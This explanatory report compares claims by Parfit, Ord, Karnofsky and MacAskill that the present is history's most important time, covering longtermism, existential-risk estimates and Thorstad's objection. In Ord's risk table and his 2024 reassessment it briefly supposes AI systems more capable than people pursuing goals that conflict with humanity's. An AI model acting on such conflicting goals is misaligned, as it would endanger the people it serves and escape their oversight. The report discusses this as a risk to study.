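# Hinge of history, the Precipice and the most important century: what each claim says

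## Four claims about the present, and the terms they use

The British philosopher Derek Parfit called the present age the "hinge of history", meaning that humanity's whole future may depend on what happens in it. He first expressed the idea in the 1980s. Since then, several other writers have made similar-sounding claims, and philosophers have begun to debate whether any of them is true. Much of the debate has been among people connected with effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can. The question has practical importance for them because anyone who wants to help future generations must choose between acting now and saving resources for people who come later, and that choice depends partly on how unusual the present is.

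Four versions of the claim have drawn most of the attention, and Parfit's is the oldest. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he wrote that the next few centuries "will be the most important in human history", and in *On What Matters* (2011) he wrote, "We live during the hinge of history."

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that we live during "the most important era of human history", because humanity has become powerful enough to destroy itself but not yet wise enough to be safe.

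In 2021, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote the *Most important century* series on his blog, Cold Takes. He argues the twenty-first century "could be the most important century ever for humanity", most likely because of advanced AI.

The remaining claim is that we are "among the very most influential people ever", out of an astronomical number of people who will ever live. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, formulates this claim in order to argue against it. He labels it HH and concludes that it is quite unlikely to be true. He wrote the chapter for a volume in Parfit's honour and opens it with Parfit's remarks, but warns that his version of the claim may be quite far from anything Parfit would have endorsed.

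Readers have often overlooked that warning. EA Forum's *Hinge of history*, a reference page on the effective altruism movement's online forum, names Parfit, Ord and Karnofsky as supporters of a single "hinge of history hypothesis", on which humanity now has disproportionate influence over the long-term future. In a 2020 BBC Future article, excerpted as History News Network's *Are We Living at the "Hinge of History"?*, Richard Fisher traces to Parfit the idea that people alive today are uniquely influential. But the passage Fisher quotes is about the speed of technological change and the powers it will bring, and in it Parfit does not rank people alive today against anyone else. Ord's own wording also varies in conversation. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's podcast on *The Precipice* (2020), he called these few centuries "perhaps the most crucial time" in humanity's history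 and future, which is slightly weaker than the sentence in his book and covers the future as well as the past.

### The shared vocabulary

In all four claims, the present matters because of what comes after it. The moral view behind that concern is longtermism. MacAskill (2019), in *'Longtermism'*, distinguishes a modest form, which says that improving the long-run future is one key moral priority of our time, from a strong form, which says that it is *the* key priority. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, use "longtermism" for the strong form, the view that effects on the very long-run future are the main thing that makes actions better or worse. This report follows that convenient usage. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, compare humanity to a teenager choosing what to study. How much the teenager enjoys the next few months counts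 for something, but the effect on the rest of their life counts for much more.

Their own formulation is more careful than the analogy. They argue that, in the most important decisions people face today, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good then than in the near future. They count the far future as starting surprisingly late, say a hundred years after the decision. The thesis is comparative, so a longtermist can agree that insecticide-treated bednets save a life for about $4,000, and that buying them is very good, while still holding that some other use of the money does more good.

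Comparisons of this kind rest on expected value, the average of an action's possible results, each weighted by its probability. A ticket with a one in ten chance of winning £50 has an expected value of £5. Possible futures differ so much in size that the largest one a person takes at all seriously tends to determine most of the expected value. Suppose that humanity will most likely number 10 billion people per century for a million years. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a 1 per cent chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years makes the expected number of future people about a hundred times larger, whereas a 50 per cent chance that there will be nobody only halves it.

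People disagree about whether one should reason this way when the probabilities are very small, and Greaves and MacAskill concede that their argument may depend on doing so. Ord shares their concern for the far future, but he told the Future of Life Institute that he had always found the argument from a tiny chance and an enormous population "a bit like a trick". He prefers to add other reasons for protecting the future, such as a debt to past generations for what they handed down to us.

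Ord defines an existential catastrophe as an event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential, which is roughly the value of the best futures realistically open to us. He includes three kinds of event: extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation, and a dystopia with no way out. A nuclear war followed by a famine that left no survivors would be an existential catastrophe. Even the Black Death, which killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people, was not one, because civilisation there survived and later flourished.

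Greaves surveys rival definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. One defines existential catastrophe as a loss of expected value, whereas Ord defines it as a loss of potential. For example, a political upheaval might leave the best futures possible but a thousand times less likely. Expected value would fall sharply, while potential, in the sense of what could still happen, would be unchanged.

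Existential risk is the probability of an existential catastrophe over a given period, which must be stated for the figure to mean anything. Even a risk that sounds tolerable, such as 1 per cent, leaves humanity only about a 37 per cent chance of lasting another ten thousand years if it recurs every century. This is why the astronomer Carl Sagan's phrase "time of perils" recurs in this literature. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), Sagan used it for a period that a civilisation may pass through, when it has acquired the means to destroy itself but has not yet made itself safe. It matters that this period can end because, as MacAskill observes, if the danger never fell, we could not expect a very long future, and much of the reason for thinking that preventing extinction is enormously valuable would disappear.

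Extinction has obvious long-run effects, but it is less obvious that anything else does. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, discusses a common objection to trying to improve the far future in other ways, which is that the effects of what we do "wash out" over long enough periods. Lock-in, an event after which one set of values or institutions controls the future more or less permanently, would be an exception. For example, a dictator who never died and whose police were machines that could not be bribed would have locked in his rule.

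People who work on the question consider the example less fanciful than it sounds. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the same paper, lists possible mechanisms including a global concentration of power, the first immortal beings, and institutions enforced by artificial general intelligence (AI that matches the full range of human abilities). The author thinks such mechanisms are fairly likely to arrive within our lifetimes, though he is not very confident.

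Lock-in and existential catastrophe overlap but are not the same. A permanent tyranny would be both, while permanent institutions that were wise and tolerant would be a lock-in but not a catastrophe. Ord sometimes uses "lock-in" to cover extinction as well, because extinction also leaves humanity "locked into a bad set of futures". But no values control a world without people, so the narrower meaning is clearer.

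A prior is the probability a person assigns to a claim before weighing the specific evidence for it. MacAskill gives the example of the chance that he is one of the hundred funniest people in Scotland. Scotland has about 5.4 million inhabitants, so his prior should be 100 in 5.4 million, or one in 54,000. A comedian who fills a Glasgow theatre every night would have good grounds for a much higher probability after considering that evidence. One of the main disagreements about the present's importance is how far evidence should move someone who starts with a very low prior.

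The last pair of terms, direct spending and investing, describes two ways to use resources. Direct spending means using them to do good now, as when a donor gives $100 for bednets. Investing means growing them for later use. MacAskill calculates that at a real return of 5 per cent a year, a fund would be about 17,000 times as large after 200 years, and the donor's successors could spend it on whatever they then judged best. He also counts some uses of time as investment, such as a year's work persuading other people to become altruists, who will do good in turn.

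### An election, and four questions

Even with these terms defined, "the most important time" is ambiguous, as a local election shows. It could mean the day when the most people vote or the day when an extra canvasser would change the most votes. Suppose a town of 20,000 voters can vote by post or in person over three weeks, with the polls closing on a Saturday. On that Saturday 12,000 people vote, but nearly all of them decided long ago and every party has volunteers out, so an extra canvasser changes perhaps two votes. On a Tuesday about two weeks earlier, only 500 people vote, but an extra canvasser changes ten votes because many people still have postal ballots at home and nobody else is canvassing.

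Saturday is the more important day in the sense that the town settles more of the result then, but one more person's work makes a greater difference on Tuesday, which makes Tuesday more important in a second sense. A candidate who confused the two senses would send her volunteers out on the wrong day.

A period of history can be important in the same two senses. In the first, its importance is how much of the long-run future's value people collectively settle during it. The second is closer to what MacAskill calls influentialness, the expected good that one can do by spending a unit of resources directly at a given time. A period could rank very high in one sense and low in the other. For example, a great deal might be settled in years when one more person could achieve very little, because a great many people were already working on the decisive problem or because nobody knew how to affect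 the outcome.

Four questions bring out differences of this kind, and they apply to each of the claims.

1. Which period does the author mean? A three-week campaign can decide an election although no single day of it did. In the same way, a stretch of several centuries might be decisive while the years in which any particular person lives and works are nothing out of the ordinary.

2. Which quantity is supposed to be unusually large? Votes cast and votes changed are two candidates in the election. For a period of history the candidates include the danger of an existential catastrophe, the share of the future's value that people settle, and the good that one person can do with a given sum. A high level of danger is a different thing from a good opportunity to reduce it.

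3. Compared with what? That Saturday may have been the busiest day of the campaign and a sleepy one by the standards of the last general election. An author who writes "the most important" may be ranking the present against the past alone, against the next thousand years, or against every moment there will ever be. The larger the field, the harder it is to come first, and a field that includes a civilisation spread across the galaxy is very large indeed.

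4. How confident is the author? A campaign manager who tells her volunteers that Tuesday could decide the election has committed herself to less than one who says that it will. She has committed herself to less again if she adds "provided we are still in the race by then". Claims about the long-run future often carry a condition of that sort, usually that humanity survives long enough to have one, and a writer can be nearly certain of the conditional claim while doubting that the condition will hold.

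## Parfit: the next few centuries are the most dangerous and decisive

Parfit made his claim about the present several times over more than thirty years, but never as his main subject. As MacAskill points out, Parfit simply asserts it in his books, without arguing for or against it. His wording changed, however, and the later versions include reasons that the earliest one lacks.

### From moral theory to the history of the universe

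The earliest version of the claim is half a sentence in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Introducing Part Four, which deals with future generations, Parfit calls the topic "the most important part of our moral theory" because, he says, no period of human history will matter more than the next few centuries. He uses the claim to explain why the topic deserves attention, and takes the claim itself for granted.

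Parfit also discusses the non-identity problem, which arises because our choices affect who will be born. In his example, a 14-year-old girl decides to have a child and gives him a bad start in life. If she had waited, she would have had a different child, and this one, whose life is worth living, would never have existed. So her decision was not worse for him, yet Parfit and most people who consider the case think she should have waited. A government faces the same puzzle when it chooses a policy that may cause a catastrophe centuries later, because the policy will also affect who is alive by then. Parfit was sure there must be an objection to such a policy, but he admitted at the end of the book that he had not found the principle that would explain it.

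Parfit comes closest to giving a reason for his claim about the next few centuries four pages after making it. He writes that science has given our generation great ability both to affect future people and to predict those effects. That distinguishes us from our ancestors, but not from our descendants, who will presumably be better at both.

Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011) goes further, in a paragraph near the end of the second volume. He writes that the world has never changed as fast, and that we will soon have even greater power to change our surroundings, ourselves and those who come after us. He calls the next few centuries humanity's "most dangerous and decisive period". If we act wisely during them, he says, humanity will survive, and our descendants could then settle other parts of the galaxy if they had to.

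A period can be dangerous without being decisive, because surviving it settles very little if an equally dangerous one follows. Parfit can call the next few centuries decisive because he expects the danger to fall afterwards. He expressed that expectation more directly in the book's third volume, writing that our descendants or successors could end the risks to humanity's survival by spreading through the galaxy (Parfit, 2017).

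In a June 2015 talk at the Oxford Union, which MacAskill quotes at length, Parfit said that we are living at the most critical part of human history. He also thought it fairly likely that there are no intelligent beings elsewhere in the observable universe. If so, he said, we may be living in "the most critical part of the history of the universe", because only we could give rise to a civilisation that fills the galaxy, lasts for billions of years and offers much better lives than most people have now.

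The absence of other intelligent life means that more depends on us, because there is no other civilisation that might fill the galaxy after we had gone. It does not make our situation more dangerous. Parfit already had this thought in 2011. A blog review, *On What Matters Volume 2 by Derek Parfit* (2021), quotes closing lines where he writes that, if the universe contains no other rational beings, humanity and its successors may determine "whether it will all be worth it".

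In the talk, Parfit also gave one argument for the claim. He said that human history might soon end in many ways, the simplest being a really large asteroid, and that settling other parts of space would protect us against quite a lot of them. Once people have spread out, the situation will be less critical. (He thought nuclear war was probably not one of the ways history might end, although in 1984 he had used it as his example of how we could destroy mankind.) MacAskill replies that the gain in safety may be small. The argument is also incomplete. It gives a reason to expect the future to be safer than the present, but humanity has always lived on a single planet, so it gives no reason to think the present is more dangerous than the past. For that, Parfit has to rely on his remarks about our growing powers.

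### Why extinction matters so much

By 2011 Parfit had concluded that what now matters most is that we avoid ending human history. He had explained on the last two pages of *Reasons and Persons* why extinction would be so bad. There he compares three outcomes, each worse than the one before: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people, he says, believe the greater difference is between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent, but he believes the difference between that war and extinction is very much greater.

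At today's population of about 8 billion, the 99 per cent war would kill more than 7.9 billion people, and killing everyone would add only 80 million deaths, so the common view is easy to understand. Parfit rejects it because of what would happen afterwards. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If this possible history were compressed into a day, 5,000 years of civilisation would take up a little under half a second. Eighty million survivors could start again, and their descendants could have the rest of that billion years.

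This assumes that the survivors would recover. If the war left them permanently unable to rebuild civilisation, it would be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense, and most of the difference between the two wars would disappear.

Parfit also has to assume that people do not matter less because they live later. In cost-benefit analysis, economists commonly discount future effects by a fixed percentage each year. He points out that, at a rate of 5 per cent, a billion deaths five centuries from now would matter less than a single death next year, and the loss of the next billion years would hardly count. He thinks such discounting is indefensible. If someone leaves broken glass in a wood and it wounds a child a hundred years later, the delay does not excuse them.

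The non-identity problem is also relevant here. On one principle, an act cannot be wrong if it would be worse for no one. In *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, Parfit (2017) observed that this principle would permit us all to have no children and so end human history, since that would be worse for no one. He considered the principle deeply mistaken, given what our successors could achieve in the next million or billion years. The ethics of future generations, which he called the most important part of moral theory, therefore has to explain why extinction is bad.

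Parfit thought that people could agree with him about the two wars without being utilitarians. Classical utilitarians would agree because extinction would prevent so much happiness. One of them, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, held that destroying mankind would be by far the greatest conceivable crime. Parfit also expected agreement from people who see little value in a mere sum of happiness and care most about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. They would object that extinction would prevent the highest achievements of these kinds, which are still to come.

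All of these people assume that the future would be worth having. Parfit returned to that question in 2011. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher who worked with MacAskill at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, notes that the final section of Parfit's 2011 work considers the value of all future history, in which people will continue to suffer as well as to love. Parfit was inclined to believe that the past had contained more happiness than suffering and had, in that sense, been worth it.

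Comparing the two wars shows how great a loss extinction would be, but not that our own time is special. Extinction in the Roman period would have been just as great a loss, since the same billion years lay ahead. Parfit thinks the difference is that people can now cause it. If he is also right that the danger will later fall, an unusually large share of the future depends on the centuries before it does.

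### How much Parfit claims

In both books, the period Parfit describes is the next few centuries. He does not single out the present century or the lifetimes of people now alive.

Parfit's claim is about how dangerous the period is and how much depends on it. This is close to the importance of a period, as opposed to its influentialness. The "we" who must act wisely are humanity as a whole, and he makes no claim about how much one person or one donation can achieve. In the 2017 volume he does say that rich individuals ought to transfer at least ten per cent of what they inherit or earn to the world's poorest people, but there he is writing about global poverty.

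Parfit compares these centuries with all of human history, including the future. Although "human history" could mean only the past, he uses a very similar phrase in the passage about the two wars for a span that includes the next billion years. MacAskill also reads the comparison broadly, and remarks that the claim would not be very strong if these centuries stood out only among the next thousand years.

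Parfit gives no probability, and as far as MacAskill knows, he never said how likely humanity is to survive. He states the claim about human history without qualification in both books, but qualifies the claim about the universe with an "if" and a "may".

### MacAskill's conditional reading

Under HH, MacAskill's own version, we are among the most influential of an astronomical number of people, so HH can be true only if humanity survives for a very long time. MacAskill accepts that Parfit would not necessarily have called HH very likely. But he thinks Parfit would have agreed that if civilisation gets through the next few centuries, people alive today are among the most influential of the trillions upon trillions who will ever live.

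From this, MacAskill estimates what probability Parfit would have given HH. MacAskill finds it hard to believe that humanity is extremely likely to destroy itself, and he reasons that if Parfit agreed, Parfit would have given HH a probability of more than 10 per cent. For example, someone who gave humanity a 50 per cent chance of surviving, and was 60 per cent confident that we are among the most influential people if it does, would give HH a probability of 30 per cent.

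The conditional claim goes further than Parfit did, partly because it is about the people alive today rather than a period of several centuries. Suppose that "a few centuries" means 300 years and that all the decisive choices will fall within one working life of 40 years. Seven or eight working lives fit into that period, so someone who knew only that Parfit's claim was true would give her own about a one in seven chance of being the decisive one. MacAskill calls his version "somewhat bolder" than Parfit's. He prefers it because he wants to know whether altruists should spend their money now. If the best time to spend it is a hundred years away, they should save, even though the next few centuries are still the most important in history.

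The conditional claim also shifts the subject from what humanity settles collectively to what one person can do, and these can differ, as in the election. Parfit could have accepted that we live in the decisive period and still thought that most people, including most altruists, can do little about how it turns out.

HH also differs from Parfit's claim in assuming that humanity will survive, which Parfit thought was in doubt. Mogensen (2022) objects in *The hinge of history hypothesis* that MacAskill is at least addressing a different question from Parfit's.

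### Ethics at a very early stage

MacAskill sees a tension between the hinge of history and Parfit's belief that non-religious ethics is still at an early stage. In the last section of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit writes that very few atheists made ethics their life's work before the recent past. He names Hume and Sidgwick, and allows that Buddha and Confucius may have been earlier cases. Most of the atheist philosophers who followed Sidgwick wrote only about the meaning of moral language and whether ethics is objective. It was only in the 1960s that many people began to study non-religious ethics systematically, and Parfit thought it could make more progress than any other art or science. As late as 2011, he wrote that "our normative thinking is still in its childhood".

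If he was right, people in a few centuries may know much better than we do what is worth doing. MacAskill argues that they could then spend resources in more valuable ways, which would make them more influential than we are. He adds that if we are badly enough mistaken about morality, even our best-intended efforts could be doing harm. This is a serious problem for HH, because influentialness depends on people's knowledge as well as their opportunities.

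MacAskill says the tension is with the hinge of history as he defines it, and it is not a problem for Parfit's own claim. People can have a decisive effect on the future without being wise. For example, a trainee left alone in an archive for one night could burn it down by accident. That night may be the most decisive in the archive's history, even though she cannot yet read most of the documents and later scholars would make far better use of a research grant.

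Parfit's two beliefs support each other. Extinction would prevent further moral progress, among other things, so the more progress is still to come, the worse extinction would be, and the more depends on the centuries when it is most likely.

Parfit's view still raises a practical difficulty, because he thinks our survival depends on acting wisely while ethics is at such an early stage. In 1984 he even recommended concealing the non-identity problem from the people who decide whether to expand nuclear energy. He thought they would be more likely to decide correctly if they kept believing, falsely, that a risky policy would be against the interests of the people it eventually killed. The immaturity of ethics may matter less for preventing extinction, because people with very different moral views can already agree on that goal. But Parfit also expected that we would soon have the power to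 transform ourselves and our successors. The immaturity of ethics matters more there, because using that power well requires a view about what kind of beings our successors should be.

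## Ord: humanity is in a period of unsustainable existential risk

Parfit thought our powers were growing fast while our ethics was still in its childhood. Ord starts from a similar gap in *The Precipice*, writing that humanity's wisdom has lagged behind its power, growing "only falteringly, if at all". Parfit said little about the dangerous period except that it covers the next few centuries. Ord gives it a starting date and a probability of disaster, and argues that it cannot last much longer than a few centuries.

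### The period since 1945

The Precipice is Ord's name for the period in which the dangers people create are greater than those from nature. He dates its beginning to 16 July 1945, the day of the first atomic explosion, according to *Trinity*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's forum. The date marks a threshold more than a sudden jump in danger, since the few bombs built that year could not have destroyed humanity and the large arsenals came later. Ord compares humanity to travellers who come through a mountain pass and find that the only way on is a crumbling ledge above a drop. They cannot stay on the ledge, but there is safer ground beyond it.

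Ord illustrates the danger with an episode from the Cuban Missile Crisis. On 27 October 1962 a US warship dropped low-explosive depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 to force it to the surface. The submarine was out of radio contact, and its crew did not know whether war had begun. It carried a nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his men to prepare it, and the political officer, who held the other half of the firing key, agreed. On any of the other three submarines in the group, their agreement would have been enough to launch it. But the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be aboard B-59, and he refused to approve the launch.

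A nuclear war might well have followed if he had agreed. It is much less clear that the war would have been an existential catastrophe, and Ord later said there is no known scientific pathway from a war fought with current arsenals to human extinction. The episode is good evidence that people control nuclear weapons badly, but weaker evidence that humanity has come close to its end.

Ord takes the outline of his story from Sagan, and opens his first chapter with the passage from *Pale Blue Dot* that introduces the "time of perils". In it, Sagan imagines that on many planets life appears, then intelligence, and then a technological species discovers that knowledge of nature's laws can save lives or take them on an unprecedented scale. Some civilisations limit what they allow themselves to do and survive, while others perish. Ord applies this story to humanity and adds numerical estimates of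 the risk.

### One in six

In 2020 Ord estimated a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years, which he compared to Russian roulette. A review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sets out the main components of this estimate. Ord also gave a figure for natural risks.

| Source of risk | Ord's 2020 estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| All natural risks together | 1 in 10,000 |
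| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| AI more capable than people, with goals that conflict with ours | 1 in 10 |
| Total, including risks not listed here | 1 in 6 |

Ord's estimate of natural risk has the best evidence behind it, because humanity has already survived for about 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards such as asteroids and volcanoes had carried a risk of 1 per cent per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been about two in a billion, so the true risk is almost certainly much lower. A risk of one in 2,000 per century would have given humanity a 37 per cent chance of surviving this long, so our survival alone does not rule it out. Ord also uses the fossil record to reach his lower estimate.

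Nothing similar is available for engineered pandemics or advanced AI, which make up about four-fifths of Ord's total risk estimate. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reviewer points out that we have little hard evidence about unprecedented events, and that someone more sceptical of such estimates might put the risk this century at one in 1,000 instead of one in six.

A reader who rejects Ord's figures for AI and pandemics can still agree that human-made risk has overtaken natural risk. His estimates for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage add up to about 0.3 per cent, thirty times his estimate for natural risk.

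### Why the period must be short

If the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity would have a 40 per cent chance of lasting five centuries, a 16 per cent chance of lasting ten and less than a 3 per cent chance of lasting twenty. Ord also expects the risk to keep rising with technology unless people make a serious effort to reduce it. He therefore calls the situation unsustainable and expects it to last a few centuries at most, until either people bring the risk down or a catastrophe occurs.

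That conclusion is much more sensitive to the risk estimates than the claim that human-made risk exceeds natural risk. Humanity would have an even chance of lasting another 23,000 years at a risk of 0.3 per cent per century, and almost 70,000 years at the sceptic's one in 1,000. Neither level would be tolerable for ever, but neither gives any reason to expect that humanity will either reduce the risk or succumb to it within a few centuries. Ord's timetable depends on his high estimates for technologies that were still being developed when he wrote.

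Ord calls the good outcome of this period "existential security", a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. Reaching it involves dealing with the dangers that already exist and building norms and institutions that keep new ones under control. He thinks humanity should wait until then to begin the "long reflection", in which it takes its time to work out what kind of future it wants.

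The risk would have to be very low, because even small risks accumulate. A forum post, *What is existential security*, gives the example of a civilisation that could last a trillion years, until the last stars die. An annual risk of one in 100 trillion would add up to a total risk of about 1 per cent over that time. If humanity only returned to Ord's natural level of one in 10,000 per century, it could expect to last about a million years. That is five times as long as our species has existed, but a thousandth of the billion years Parfit had in mind.

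### How Ord revised the picture in 2024

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord reassessed four of the largest risks. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. He saw many changes in the risks from pandemics and AI, but no clear direction.

The news on climate was good for two reasons. The world was no longer heading for the worst of the four standard emissions scenarios, and seemed likely to end up between the lowest two. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had also narrowed its likely range for the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Much of the existential risk had come from the chance that the true figure was above the old range.

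Ord distinguishes two kinds of improvement in climate risk. People reduced emissions, which lowered the risk itself. Scientists also learned that the climate was less sensitive than they had feared, so the risk had been lower all along.

On nuclear war, he cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a collapse in funding for arms control work, and the approaching February 2026 expiry of New START, the last major treaty limiting US and Russian arsenals. The world's stockpile of warheads had been shrinking since 1986, but he now thought it more likely than not to grow.

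Covid had shown that health institutions were weaker than Ord had believed, and governments spent disappointingly little afterwards on preparing for worse pandemics. But scientists had produced several vaccines within a year, when developing one had usually taken a decade or more. He was also hopeful about cleaner indoor air and about sequencing methods that can detect an unknown pathogen in a patient or wastewater.

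On AI, he welcomed the new interest from governments and worried about the race between the largest technology companies. He thought the shift to language models had mixed effects. In the book he had focused on systems that pursue their own goals. The language models of early 2024 did not inherently do this, though he expected that people could build agents out of them. Companies have since done so, so this part of his reassessment is more dated than the rest.

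In 2024, Ord reconsidered his 2020 estimates, including the one-in-six figure, but gave no new probabilities. He had rounded the original figures, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and did not think any of them had moved far enough to change.

### What the claim contains, and how sure Ord is of it

Ord claims that existential risk is higher now than ever before, that it cannot stay this high for long, and that it will fall if humanity survives. The third claim is easy to confuse with a much weaker one.

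If people are still here in a million years, the risk must have fallen at some point, since surviving ten thousand centuries at a one-in-six risk per century is virtually impossible. Similarly, a man who plays Russian roulette every night must have given it up if he is alive in ten years, but that doesn't make him likely to give it up. Because the present level of risk is unsustainable, we can infer that the period will end, but not how likely it is to end well. Nor can we infer that people who survive the next three centuries will be safer, as they may face new dangers in place of the old ones.

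Ord can call this the most important era of human history only if he makes the stronger claim that risk has a good chance of falling soon. Similarly, Parfit could call the next few centuries decisive only because he expected the danger to pass.

In a 2020 interview about the book, Ord was asked how likely it was that we are close to a hinge of history, whether right now, this decade or this century. He replied that there was "something like a three-quarters chance".

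This is compatible with his one in six, which is the probability of a catastrophe within a hundred years, while three-quarters is roughly his confidence in the whole account, in which human-made risk has overtaken natural risk, is escalating, and must either come down or destroy us. He said that if this account is even roughly right, we are at the hinge of history, and that he hoped it was wrong. His answer is not a probability for HH, because it is about how dangerous the period is, and a single person can't necessarily do unusually much in a dangerous period.

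### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that existential risk is very high. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) and a later version, *High risk, low reward*, he argues that this usually makes work on reducing the risk less valuable, though most people would expect it to be more valuable. The more dangerous the future is as a whole, the less humanity gains by escaping any one danger, because another will probably destroy it soon afterwards.

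Ord starts from his own model in *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (2014). He found that under simple and natural assumptions, reducing existential risk has large but not overwhelming value, and he used the model to find out what else would have to be true for the value to be vast.

In the model, each century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, *v*. Each century also carries the same risk of extinction, *r*, and nothing of value happens after extinction. The probability of surviving two centuries is then (1 − *r*)², of surviving three (1 − *r*)³, and so on, so the expected value of the future is

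*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of one in six, this comes to 5*v*, or the value of five more centuries.

Suppose someone can cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* without affecting the risk in any later century. Calculating the gain takes three steps.

1. The probability of extinction this century falls from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, so the probability of surviving it rises by *fr*.
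2. Surviving this century is worth *v* for the century itself, plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for everything after it. Together these make *v*/*r*.
3. The expected gain is the extra probability of surviving multiplied by what survival is worth: *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

Because *r* cancels out, a given proportional cut in this century's risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. If *r* is one in six, cutting it by a tenth raises the chance of survival by one in 60, and survival is worth 6*v*, so the gain is a tenth of *v*. If *r* is one in 1,000, the same proportional cut raises the chance of survival by only one in 10,000, but survival is worth 1,000*v*, so the gain is again a tenth of *v*. Even eliminating this century's risk altogether would add only the value of one century.

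The gain is much larger if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is one in six this century and one in 10,000 in every later century. Surviving this century is then worth 10,000*v*, so the gain is *f* × 1/6 × 10,000*v*, or about 1,667*fv*. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 167 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk stays at one in six. The multiplier of 1,667 is the present risk divided by the later risk.

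Thorstad also gives a formula for a dangerous period that lasts several centuries. If the risk during that period is Ord's one in six, the formula produces the following gains, in multiples of *fv*.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1 in 100 per century | Later risk 1 in 1,000 | Later risk 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 17 | 167 | 1,667 |
| 3 centuries | 12 | 116 | 1,158 |
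| 10 centuries | 4 | 33 | 324 |
| 20 centuries | 1.5 | 6 | 53 |
| 50 centuries | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |

A dangerous period of three centuries, about what Ord expects, reduces the gain by less than a third, while a period of fifty centuries removes nearly all of it. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 per cent chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It makes sense for the first to spend a great deal on surviving. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time they have.

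He considers several other ways in which reducing risk could still be highly valuable. If each century is worth more than the last, the gain is larger but still modest when risk is high. For example, if the value of a century grows with the square of its number, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times the present century, whereas the same cut to a 0.2 per cent risk is worth nearly 50,000 times. Even lowering the risk by a tenth in every century to come would be worth only five-ninths of a century if the risk started at 20 per cent.

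Thorstad's objection is compatible with much of Ord's thesis. He does not deny that the risk is high, and in his model humanity cannot survive for long if it stays high. He shows that the enormous value of reducing risk now depends on Ord's remaining claim, that the risk will fall soon and by a very large factor.

One possible reply is that Ord's case rests on more than the size of the future. According to the reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Ord also appeals to the harm a catastrophe would do to people alive at the time, what we owe past generations, the virtues of humanity as a whole and the possibility that we are the only rational beings in the universe. Some of these reasons would still hold if the future were certain to be short. A one in six chance of a catastrophe this century would be alarming because of the danger to people alive today, and Thorstad accepts that some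 ways of reducing risk may be worth their cost on those grounds alone. But the argument for treating existential risk as vastly more important than, say, poverty depends mainly on the size of the future.

Another reply is that nobody needs to be confident that the risk will fall. Someone who sees only a one in ten chance that it will fall from one in six to one in 10,000 after this century, and otherwise expects it to stay the same, should still put the gain at about 168*fv. In an online exchange about his argument, Thorstad conceded that on many assumptions even a one in a million chance of a strong version of the time of perils would be enough to restore astronomical value. But a one in a million chance of the fall described here adds less than 0.002*fv, so the strong version would need later centuries to be far safer than that, or far more valuable than ours. Relying on such a small probability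 also brings back the doubts Ord has expressed about tiny chances and enormous stakes.

### Reasons to expect the risk to fall

Sagan and Ord both hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord describes humanity as a single agent in its youth, which can grow up by acquiring "civilisational virtues" such as prudence, patience and unity. Thorstad finds this too vague to support the required fall in risk. Taking unity as an example, he notes that a government that cared about all of humanity would look after twenty times as many people as the government of a country with 5 per cent of the world's population, and less than seven times as many as India's or China's. A twentyfold increase in concern about existential risk would help, but Thorstad thinks risk has to fall by much more than that.

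This calculation probably underestimates what unity could do. It measures how much more a united humanity would care about the risks, but some of the risks exist only because humanity is divided. Countries with a common government would have no reason to aim nuclear missiles at each other. Thorstad makes a stronger point when he asks why we should expect such changes within a few centuries, and the evidence Ord reviews is mixed. People have deliberately reduced one risk by bringing down expected emissions. The world's nuclear stockpile also shrank for decades, but Ord later came to expect it to grow again, and existential security requires gains that last.

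Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020) offers an economic reason. In his model, society divides its workers between producing consumer goods, which increases existential risk, and producing safety, which reduces it. As people grow richer, extra consumption benefits them less and they have more to lose by dying. Past some level of wealth, it therefore makes sense to keep moving workers and researchers into safety. Risk rises at first, perhaps for several centuries, and then falls towards zero. Under certain conditions, it falls fast enough to give humanity a real chance of lasting for billions of years.

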